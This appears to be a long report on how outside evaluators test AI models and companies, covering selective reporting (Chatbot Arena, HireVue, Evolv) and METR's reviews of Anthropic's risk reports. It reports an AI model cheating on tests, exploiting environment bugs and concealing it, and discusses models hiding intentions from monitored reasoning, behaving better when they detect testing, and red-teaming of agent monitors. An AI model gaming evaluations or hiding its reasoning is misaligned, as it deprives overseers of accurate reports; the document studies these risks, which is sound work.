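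But that is also an argument for delaying release or restricting access until the safeguards hold up better. The case for fixing problems later is strongest when the company can still change the safeguards and the damage in the meantime is small. It is much weaker for a model like gpt-oss, because the company cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Fixing problems later also does little about harm that occurs inside the company before release.

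A staged release gives developers some of the benefits of both approaches. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to "trusted partners" (its term, as reported by R&D World) on 26 June, 13 days before the public release. It kept testing the safeguards during this preview. A finding from those 13 days could still change what the public received, though the partners already had the model.

### Assessing the company at regular intervals

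METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release does not adequately manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public has it. It now proposes assessing how a company develops and uses AI internally. METR would examine past incidents and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. It would also ask whether the company's AI agents could cause serious harm without anyone noticing, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

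The case for this approach is that many relevant facts concern the company rather than a single model. METR's *Updates* page describes two exercises, published in March and October 2026, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. They found new weaknesses at both companies. A company can fix such weaknesses whenever it learns of them, and the fixes can protect against later models as well as the current one.

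Regular assessments can also be late. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered February and March 2026 but appeared in May. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. A company could start using a new model internally, and even release it, between assessments.

Companies are also under less pressure to act on a periodic assessment. Before a launch, managers have to decide whether to release the model, and a serious finding can change their decision. A company that receives a finding during its normal work can accept it and carry on, unless it has agreed in advance which findings would make it stop. Periodic assessments also cannot show whether a new model's safeguards work, because that requires testing the model itself. METR does both kinds of work. It evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in the same months as its second company-wide risk assessment exercise,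 which ran from August to October 2026.

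## How do companies' accounts differ from what evaluators found?

Most people learn what an outside evaluator found from the company that sponsored the work. A company can quote the evaluator accurately and still mislead readers by quoting selectively. It can publish only the best of many results, present a narrow finding as a broad one, drop the caveats, or report only how a system performed with its safeguards on. Some of the best-documented cases come from a chatbot leaderboard, hiring software and weapons scanners, where outsiders saw more of the testing than AI developers usually allow.

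### The best of 27 models

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of the models it faced. The press and the industry take the rankings seriously.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model privately and leave the lower scores unpublished. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google between January and March. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the site.

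Private testing can raise a company's score even if none of its variants is better than the others. Suppose that all 27 have the same true score, μ, and that their measured scores differ only by chance, because different visitors voted on different prompts. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, each variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 2σ above μ. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the company's highest score would be about μ + 2σ, compared with μ for a company that tested only one variant.

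The researchers tested this on a small scale by submitting the same Cohere model twice without telling the site. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is roughly 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would gain a little over 20 points by luck.

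Arena, the company that runs the site, disputed much of the paper. It replied that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so they gave no evidence of a real difference. That is true, but a company that keeps only its highest score benefits from such chance differences. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Both estimates can be right, because σ shrinks as votes accumulate. The gains that Singh and colleagues simulated are a poor guide, since the paper reports about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

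A company's variants may also be too similar to count as 27 separate attempts. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that 27 related variants can require the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely their scores move together. That would reduce the expected gain calculated above from 2σ to roughly 1.2–1.8σ. Yang and Chen also examined a different leaderboard, where all models answer the same questions. In 391 of 394 claims that one model beat the next, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if nobody had tested in private.

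Nobody outside Meta and Arena can say how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores and the 27 variants were probably not equally good. Choosing the highest scorer may have helped Meta find a better model, which Arena considers a good use of its site. Arena also pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison objected that Arena had not addressed the main problem, which was that companies could still test dozens of models and quietly drop the weaker ones.

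Arena has since changed how it labels such scores. Its September 2025 policy, issued under the name LMArena (2025), still lets providers test several variants in private, but it treats the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes remove the element of luck because the provider did not use them to choose the model. Readers still do not learn how many variants the provider tried.

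Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company's published results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. Readers could therefore have credited one model with a set of scores that no single model had achieved.

The same arithmetic applies to tests for dangerous abilities, where a company would prefer a low score. The lowest of 27 equally noisy, independent results would fall about two standard deviations below the true level. A reader who sees one reassuring result needs to know how many other results there were.

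### One audited product, many products advertised

HireVue sells software that scores job candidates on recorded video interviews and games. In spring 2020, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the author Cathy O'Neil, checked one use of this software for bias. The software ranked early-career applicants on eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

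ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) sets out several limits on its conclusions. The firm examined only HireVue's pre-built assessments, not the custom ones, which predict outcomes such as a candidate's future sales. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case to study, and described that case as "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It checked whether the software's scores matched those of trained human reviewers or psychometric tests, which does not show whether high scorers go on to do the job well. It also relied on HireVue's account of which planned fixes were complete.

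HireVue released the audit in January 2021. Its press release described the same case as "a representative use case" and quoted ORCAA's main finding as "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" (HireVue, 2021). ORCAA's report was about the pre-built assessments, and its original wording was "The assessments". By replacing "The" with its own name, HireVue made the finding seem to apply to all its assessments.

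The press release also announced that HireVue had removed visual analysis, such as scoring how a candidate's face moves, from all new assessments. ORCAA's report adds that the company was still removing it from older models as each came up for annual review. An applicant who read only the press release might not have realised that an employer could still be using an older model with visual analysis.

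The Markup (2021) reported that several news outlets had accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. HireVue replied that it had published the report and that its press release had named the specific scenario. Its chief data scientist said that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use case, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take.

HireVue deserves credit for publishing the report, because critics could check its claims against the original. The press release mentioned early-career candidates, but the overlap with other assessments was HireVue's own judgement, and ORCAA had expressly declined to call the case representative. With a slightly longer sentence, HireVue could have accurately reported ORCAA's finding that its pre-built assessments for early-career hiring work as advertised on fairness and bias.

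### The knives missing from Evolv's public report

Evolv makes scanners that use AI to pick out weapons as people walk through them. In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested them at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Evolv paid for the test, according to *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* by IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment. The 25-page public report, published in March 2022, gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3. A private version ran to 52 pages. NBC Chicago reported that the university released the private version to IPVM by mistake in response to a records request.

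In the private version, the scanner scored only 1.3 out of 3 for large knives. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reported that it missed them in 42% of 24 walkthroughs, which would mean 10 misses. NBC Chicago also gave a detection rate of 58%, though IPVM put it at 53%. The table, based on documents IPVM obtained, compares the private version and its drafts with what the public could read.

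| Private report or earlier draft | Public report |
|---|---|
| Large knives: 1.3 out of 3 | Only an average of 2.7 for eight metal-detection tests |
| Micro-compact pistols: 92% detected | No separate result |
| Evaluators recommended full transparency with potential customers | No such comment |
| Items such as umbrellas "will produce false alerts" | They "may produce false alerts" |

Averaging hid the poor result for knives. If all eight metal-detection tests counted equally, the other seven must have averaged 2.9, so the failure on knives lowered the published figure by only 0.2. The overall score of 2.84 was even less informative because it gave knife detection the same weight as a warning icon that appears when a tablet loses its connection.

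Evolv helped produce these omissions. Its staff reviewed at least 14 drafts, and one employee used tracked changes to delete the finding that the scanner did not consistently detect knives. NCS4 told the BBC that it had used the tracked changes only to collect feedback, that it had not altered individual ratings, and that evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. It did remove one rating that Evolv had called low, explaining that the evaluators had not observed the feature adequately. The score for knives stayed the same in the private report, but the public never saw it.

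Evolv presented the test as "third party validation" by a "fully independent" organisation, but NCS4 said its reports record what evaluators observe and do not validate a product's capabilities. Evolv also overstated other testing. It later withdrew a claim that the UK government had tested its scanners, according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*.

The company defended the two versions by arguing that publishing the details would give attackers a blueprint, and it offered the private report to customers who signed a non-disclosure agreement. That is a good reason to withhold which knives get through, as the BBC also did, but a weaker reason to hide that the scanner missed many large knives. A school could have used that warning to plan other checks, and an attacker would have learned much less from it than from a list of undetectable weapons.

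In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, took action against Evolv. Schools made up half of the company's business. According to the FTC, scanners at one school missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student in October 2022. One of the two counts in the complaint concerned the NCS4 test. According to the summary in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), Evolv had not disclosed that it helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at NCS4 conferences.

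Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making misleading claims about "testing, or the results of any testing". It also allowed certain schools to cancel their contracts. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, Evolv said the agency had challenged only its past marketing, not the core effectiveness of its products. That is a generous reading of the complaint, which alleged that at average settings the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives.

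### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can publish results from tests with a model's protections off, with them on, or both. Suppose testers make 100 requests for help with a biological weapon, and the model gives useful answers to 60 with the protections off and 2 with them on. If the company publishes only the second figure, readers cannot tell what would happen if someone bypassed the protections or stole the model. If it publishes only the first, they will overestimate what an ordinary user can get. With both figures, readers can see that safety depends almost entirely on the protections, and that they need to find out how well those protections withstand attack.

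*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed leading developers' safety disclosures and found that they rarely evaluated models both before and after safety mitigations were applied. Evaluation methods also varied, and the published results were often too vague to inform policy. The researchers argue that governments need both sets of results to decide who may have access to a model and what protections it needs.

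Publishing everything a model can do without safeguards could help people who want to misuse it. Bowen and colleagues' proposal would partly avoid this by requiring companies to give both sets of capability results to approved government bodies and setting a separate minimum standard for what they tell the public. This would help officials more than independent researchers, who would still depend on the public version.

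Results from tests with safeguards on describe the whole product, including its filters and monitoring. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) warns that readers may wrongly credit the product's safety to the model itself. This mistake matters if the company later offers the same model through another service with weaker filters. Samadi cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an example of fuller reporting. The card lists how often prompt injection attacks succeeded, both with and without safeguards, when the AI agent was writing code, operating a computer or browsing the web. In these attacks, someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page.

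Even a figure measured with safeguards on can make a system look safer than it is if the testers used only old attacks. Samadi cites a Google DeepMind report on prompt injection, which found that such tests can create false confidence because real attackers adapt to the defences they face. A company that reports a low attack success rate should therefore say whether its testers were allowed to adapt their attacks.

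### What system cards omit about biological and chemical tests

Readers often lack the details they would need to notice selective reporting. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025. They checked the reporting of each chemical or biological benchmark against STREAM, a checklist of the details readers need about such tests. The checklist covers the questions, grading, model version, safeguards in place, uncertainty and human performance.

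For each of 23 items, Reed and colleagues first looked for the best practice in any of the three reports. Eight items were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were at best partly met, and 7 were not met by any. No report included an example question from a benchmark, full details of how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, or a description of the evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion.

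The companies usually covered far fewer items for any single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biology questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts, so readers could see that the new model was better but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model did better than the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

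Anthropic's report described a test of 33 private questions on knowledge of biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan difficult work. A company has reason to keep most of a test like this secret, but it could publish one question with the dangerous parts removed.

These omissions are not evidence that the companies hid bad results. STREAM did not exist when the companies published the reports, and McCaslin was the first author of the paper that proposed it. Scoring also involved judgement, although two researchers assessed most tests separately and the companies could comment on the results. The sample probably makes the industry's reporting look better than it is, since Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for their time. Some other developers had published too little to compare, or nothing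 at all.

### System cards beside the evaluators' results

OpenAI's card for o3 included a test by SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, on solving problems in virology experiments. SecureBio later tested the same models itself. Reed and colleagues put the results side by side:

| | OpenAI's card | SecureBio's later test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick the one correct answer | Pick every correct answer |
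| o1 (older model) | 59% | 35% |
| o3 (newer model) | 59% | 44% |

The card suggests that o3 was no better at virology than its predecessor, but o3 scored nine points higher in SecureBio's results. The card's easier test format may have hidden this difference because both models had already reached the highest score it could usefully measure.

OpenAI does not seem to have chosen the easier test to make o3 look safer. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the card came out, and OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. The card named the format but did not explain how the format might affect the result, although it did so clearly for another test. A non-specialist reader could easily have taken the two equal scores as good news.

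The accounts of GPT-5.6 Sol are closer to each other. The table sets statements from OpenAI's card beside findings that outside evaluators published.

| Subject | OpenAI's card | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" | METR: higher detected rate than for any public model it had tested |
| AI research ability | Below the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement | METR: not significantly beyond the state of the art |
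| Biological risk | "High" capability, with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk | SecureBio: occasional hazardous information without the outer safeguards |

R&D World quoted the card's sentence on cheating beside METR's finding. The sentence is accurate, but "instances" could mean a handful of cases or hundreds. METR's comparison shows that the problem was unusually common. How the model cheated also matters. It exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

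The cheating also explains why METR's estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the higher figure lies beyond the range in which METR trusts its own test. METR considered neither figure reliable, but someone could selectively quote the lower one to reassure regulators or the higher one to sell the model.

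OpenAI and METR reached compatible conclusions about the model's AI research ability, but METR relied partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared with it, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. OpenAI acknowledged in the card's introduction that the model was highly capable in biology and said it had added safeguards. SecureBio's report also describes what could get through if the outer safeguards failed.

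### When is a short account fair?

A company cannot fit everything an evaluator found into a press release or even a long system card. Samadi judges such summaries by whether readers can still follow the reasoning from the result to the conclusion. To do that, readers need to know what the evaluator tested, what it compared the result with, whether safeguards were on, which threshold the company applied, and how much risk remains.

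A summary can lose detail without making a product look safer. In the system card for GPT-4o, an earlier model, OpenAI rated the model's ability to persuade people as "Medium" risk. The model's text only marginally crossed the line from low to medium, and its voice stayed in the low range. The label made the overall risk look slightly worse than most of the evidence suggested, but OpenAI gave the separate results below it.

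A company can often report a range in as little space as a single, overly precise figure. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, an almost fivefold spread. A company with room for only one figure could write "roughly one to six hours" without misleading readers.

The most harmful omissions are of facts that would change a reader's decision. A school worried about stabbings needs to know that a scanner misses knives, however well it detects guns. An employer buying HireVue's custom assessments needs to know that ORCAA did not audit them. Linking to the full report does not make up for a misleading summary, because many buyers will read only the summary.

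Companies can meet this standard without disclosing sensitive information. When Reed and colleagues applied STREAM, they gave companies credit for information the companies had withheld as sensitive if a third party had vouched for it.

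## What happens when a reviewer disputes a company's risk assessment?

Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its models pose little danger, and it has asked METR to check the argument. METR published five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026. It often accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it too weak. The reviews describe in unusual detail what Anthropic did about METR's objections.

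### A wrong answer corrected in the 2025 pilot

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low, though not quite negligible, for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. The report was practice for duties the company might later take on under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

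According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR began its review on 20 August 2025 and sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, some of which concerned the model's written reasoning. If a company penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them, which would mislead anyone who monitors the reasoning. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

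In this case METR's question clearly caused the change. The number of other objections also fell as drafts went back and forth, from 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones in an earlier version of the review to 3 and 9 in the published version. The counts are not strictly comparable, because METR added some issues along the way and Anthropic settled others in conversation.

The correction still depended on Anthropic's willingness to investigate itself. METR wanted to compare the company's answers with the accounts of employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one employee and found no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into one model than another. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was low, partly because Claude Opus 4 was not very capable.

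### The objections to the Opus 4.6 report

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes two major disagreements. First, models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and METR thought Anthropic had not examined closely enough whether this had made Opus 4.6 look better behaved than it was. Second, METR objected that Anthropic had very little evidence putting an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic's main evidence was a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not expect to catch dangerous new abilities reliably.

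Anthropic's risk assessment for Opus 4.6 rested on four central claims. METR agreed or mostly agreed with three, but was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It still accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR said it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

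Anthropic resolved some of METR's doubts in private, but one of its answers raised a new doubt. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models when told to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the other experiments in Anthropic's report.

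METR reviewed both the original report of 11 February and a revised version it received on 3 March. It advised readers to start with its review of the original. Otherwise, a company could fix its mistakes during the review and leave readers thinking it had made none.

### The survey of 16 employees

METR's next review, published in May 2026, covered the risk that a model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that neither Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model was likely to do this. It used AI research as an early indicator, assuming that if a model could not automate the work of Anthropic's own researchers, it could not automate dangerous research elsewhere. Opus 4.6 scored too close to the top of most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be useful, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of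 16 staff members.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey, whose crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance would have given the same answers as sixteen who each saw a 1% chance, so the result provides little evidence about whether the risk is very low.

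Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no.

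| Chance of replacing an entry-level researcher | First answers | Anthropic's summary | METR's corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| Higher | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One answer out of 16 would not have changed much by itself. The follow-up messages matter more because Anthropic sent them only to people whose answers implied a higher risk, so anyone who had underestimated the model was not asked to reconsider. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

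The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards low answers. Its opening line described it as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level for AI research, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that even neutral wording would have produced reliable answers, because its own controlled trials with software developers had left it sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

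METR's most far-reaching objection was to Anthropic's argument that its model could not *fully* automate AI research. METR replied that a model could be dangerous well before that point. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of the research, progress could still become much faster. Three months after publishing this review, METR began studying that kind of acceleration at Anthropic.

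### Why METR agreed anyway

METR concluded that the main claim in Anthropic's risk assessment of Opus 4.6 was true, but that the assessment did not adequately support it. Based only on the evidence in the assessment, METR would probably have disagreed with the claim. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other internal results, but METR did not consider these enough. It also relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been public for months without credible reports of it automating research in any dangerous field.

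METR therefore judged the risk in May using evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released the model in February. Its agreement does not show that Anthropic had good grounds for confidence at the time. Companies cannot cite months of uneventful public use when deciding whether to release a model, and if a risk assessment is wrong, people could be harmed before public use reveals the error.

The review also came too late to affect that release. METR began work on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

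METR expected Anthropic to correct its report by stating that one person had not directly answered the question and by describing the software improvements as "modest", as the survey did. METR therefore removed both issues from its updated review but left them in the original. The other objections to the survey remained, and Anthropic's conclusion did not change.

METR also suggested that future surveys offer an answer such as "<1% chance", include more people and use neutral wording. It recommended that Anthropic track other signs of progress, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power. The review does not record which of these suggestions Anthropic accepted, whereas OpenAI published its response to each recommendation from the gpt-oss reviewers.

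Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it let the review appear without redactions, even though METR had found fault with the main evidence in a published safety argument. Anthropic had let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to let Anthropic redact reviews but not veto them.

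### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report was much longer. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it ran to 186 pages and included a good deal the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. The *Risk Report* (2026) also introduced an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. METR had objected in May that full automation was the wrong thing to rule out, but nothing it published links the new threshold to that objection.

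METR reviewed two parts of the report with very different amounts of evidence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic again had a veto and redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

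METR had much more information for reviewing the section on automated research, because it was also investigating how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe they had.

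METR had also read the private version of the report and, according to KSL, found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In May, METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the evidence for it, whereas this time it questioned one of the report's conclusions.

### Eleven weeks of access

The wider investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was making progress faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether something was likely to stop it. According to METR's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, it had benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, figures on staffing and spending, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring the acceleration met METR frequently.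 Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive in a few cases, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team had internal disagreements and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Different calculations gave different results:

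| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not be surprising) |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmarks with other labs' models included | 1.4 times |

The index combines scores from many tests into a single scale. A rate of 1.9 means that in the year from October 2025, Anthropic made progress that would have taken almost two years at the earlier pace. Outsiders could hardly have established this, because the evidence includes models they had never seen. Mowshowitz noted that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

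The comparison could mislead in either direction. Most of the tests in the index have answers that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

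METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. People were still directing the work, and AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. METR found no sign of a shortage of data, computing power or ideas that would halt progress within a year, but new information had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times.

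This assessment also included staff surveys. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A 12-fold gain in employees' own work is hard to reconcile with a twofold gain in the company's progress, unless employees overestimated their gain or other work delayed the company's progress. METR considered the surveys consistent with its estimate but difficult to interpret, which fits the doubts it had expressed in May.

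### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this in its redaction summary, and the public report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

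Anthropic's redactions affected the 80% estimate most. Rodriguez noted in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company had removed most of the reasoning behind it. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) Readers can see that benchmark scores rose faster, but they have to trust METR for most of the argument that AI caused this. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for a question this important. Another expert might also have read the redacted material differently, since it had several plausible interpretations.

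Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that describing them might give other developers "a roadmap". If those developers used it to go faster, he said, the danger that worried METR would grow.

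This is a serious argument where the evidence describes techniques that a rival could copy. It is weaker for evidence about how large the effect is or whether it will continue, which governments need and competitors may find less useful. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material is of each kind. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and the same redactions protected its commercial lead. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let officials examine the evidence without publishing it.

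Anthropic had more formal power over the review in May, when it held a veto, than in November, but it did not use the veto. The most likely explanation for the difference is the kind of evidence involved. METR could explain its May objections, which were mostly about survey design, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models, but the best evidence in November was information about that training.

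### Did METR change Anthropic's mind about its threshold?

Rodriguez describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR's central estimate was almost exactly at this threshold. If research sped up twofold overall and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, a simple calculation puts the speed-up from AI alone at about 1.8 times, slightly below the threshold. The estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3, so the evidence could support either conclusion about whether Anthropic had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought from reading the report and Anthropic's policy that the company already had.

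On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it.

The order of events suggests that METR may deserve credit. It had spent 11 weeks on the question with Anthropic's specialists, and a company probably finds it harder to maintain a reassuring position after an independent group has publicly doubted it. Anthropic also knew METR's findings before 5 November because it had reviewed the report for redactions.

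But Anthropic had other reasons to change its position. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October, so it had evidence in November that it had lacked when it wrote the August report. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood under the policy. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to tell investors about important risks. METR and Anthropic were studying the same data, and Anthropic might have reached the same decision without an outside review.

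The public record of the 2025 pilot includes Anthropic's first answer, METR's request for details and the revised text, but nothing comparable is public for the threshold decision. METR may have hastened that decision or made it harder to avoid, but the timing alone is not enough to show that it did either.

Anthropic's statement did not settle the dispute about July. METR thought that the models available then had plausibly already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic based its announcement on future models. The date matters because Anthropic had planned to have certain measures in place by the time it reached the threshold. According to Rodriguez, these included specific measures to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. If METR was right about July, those measures were due before the August report came out.

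## Which releases have outside findings changed?

Outside findings have led developers to improve their tests and repair their safeguards. None of the best-documented cases shows that an outside evaluator caused a developer to delay or cancel a release.

To credit an evaluator with a change, readers need to know that the finding came first, that the change addressed it, and that the developer would not have made the change anyway. The last condition is hardest to establish because developers run their own tests and may already have found the same problem. The table grades seven cases by how well the public evidence meets these conditions. These cases are unusually well documented, so they can't show how often developers act on outside findings.

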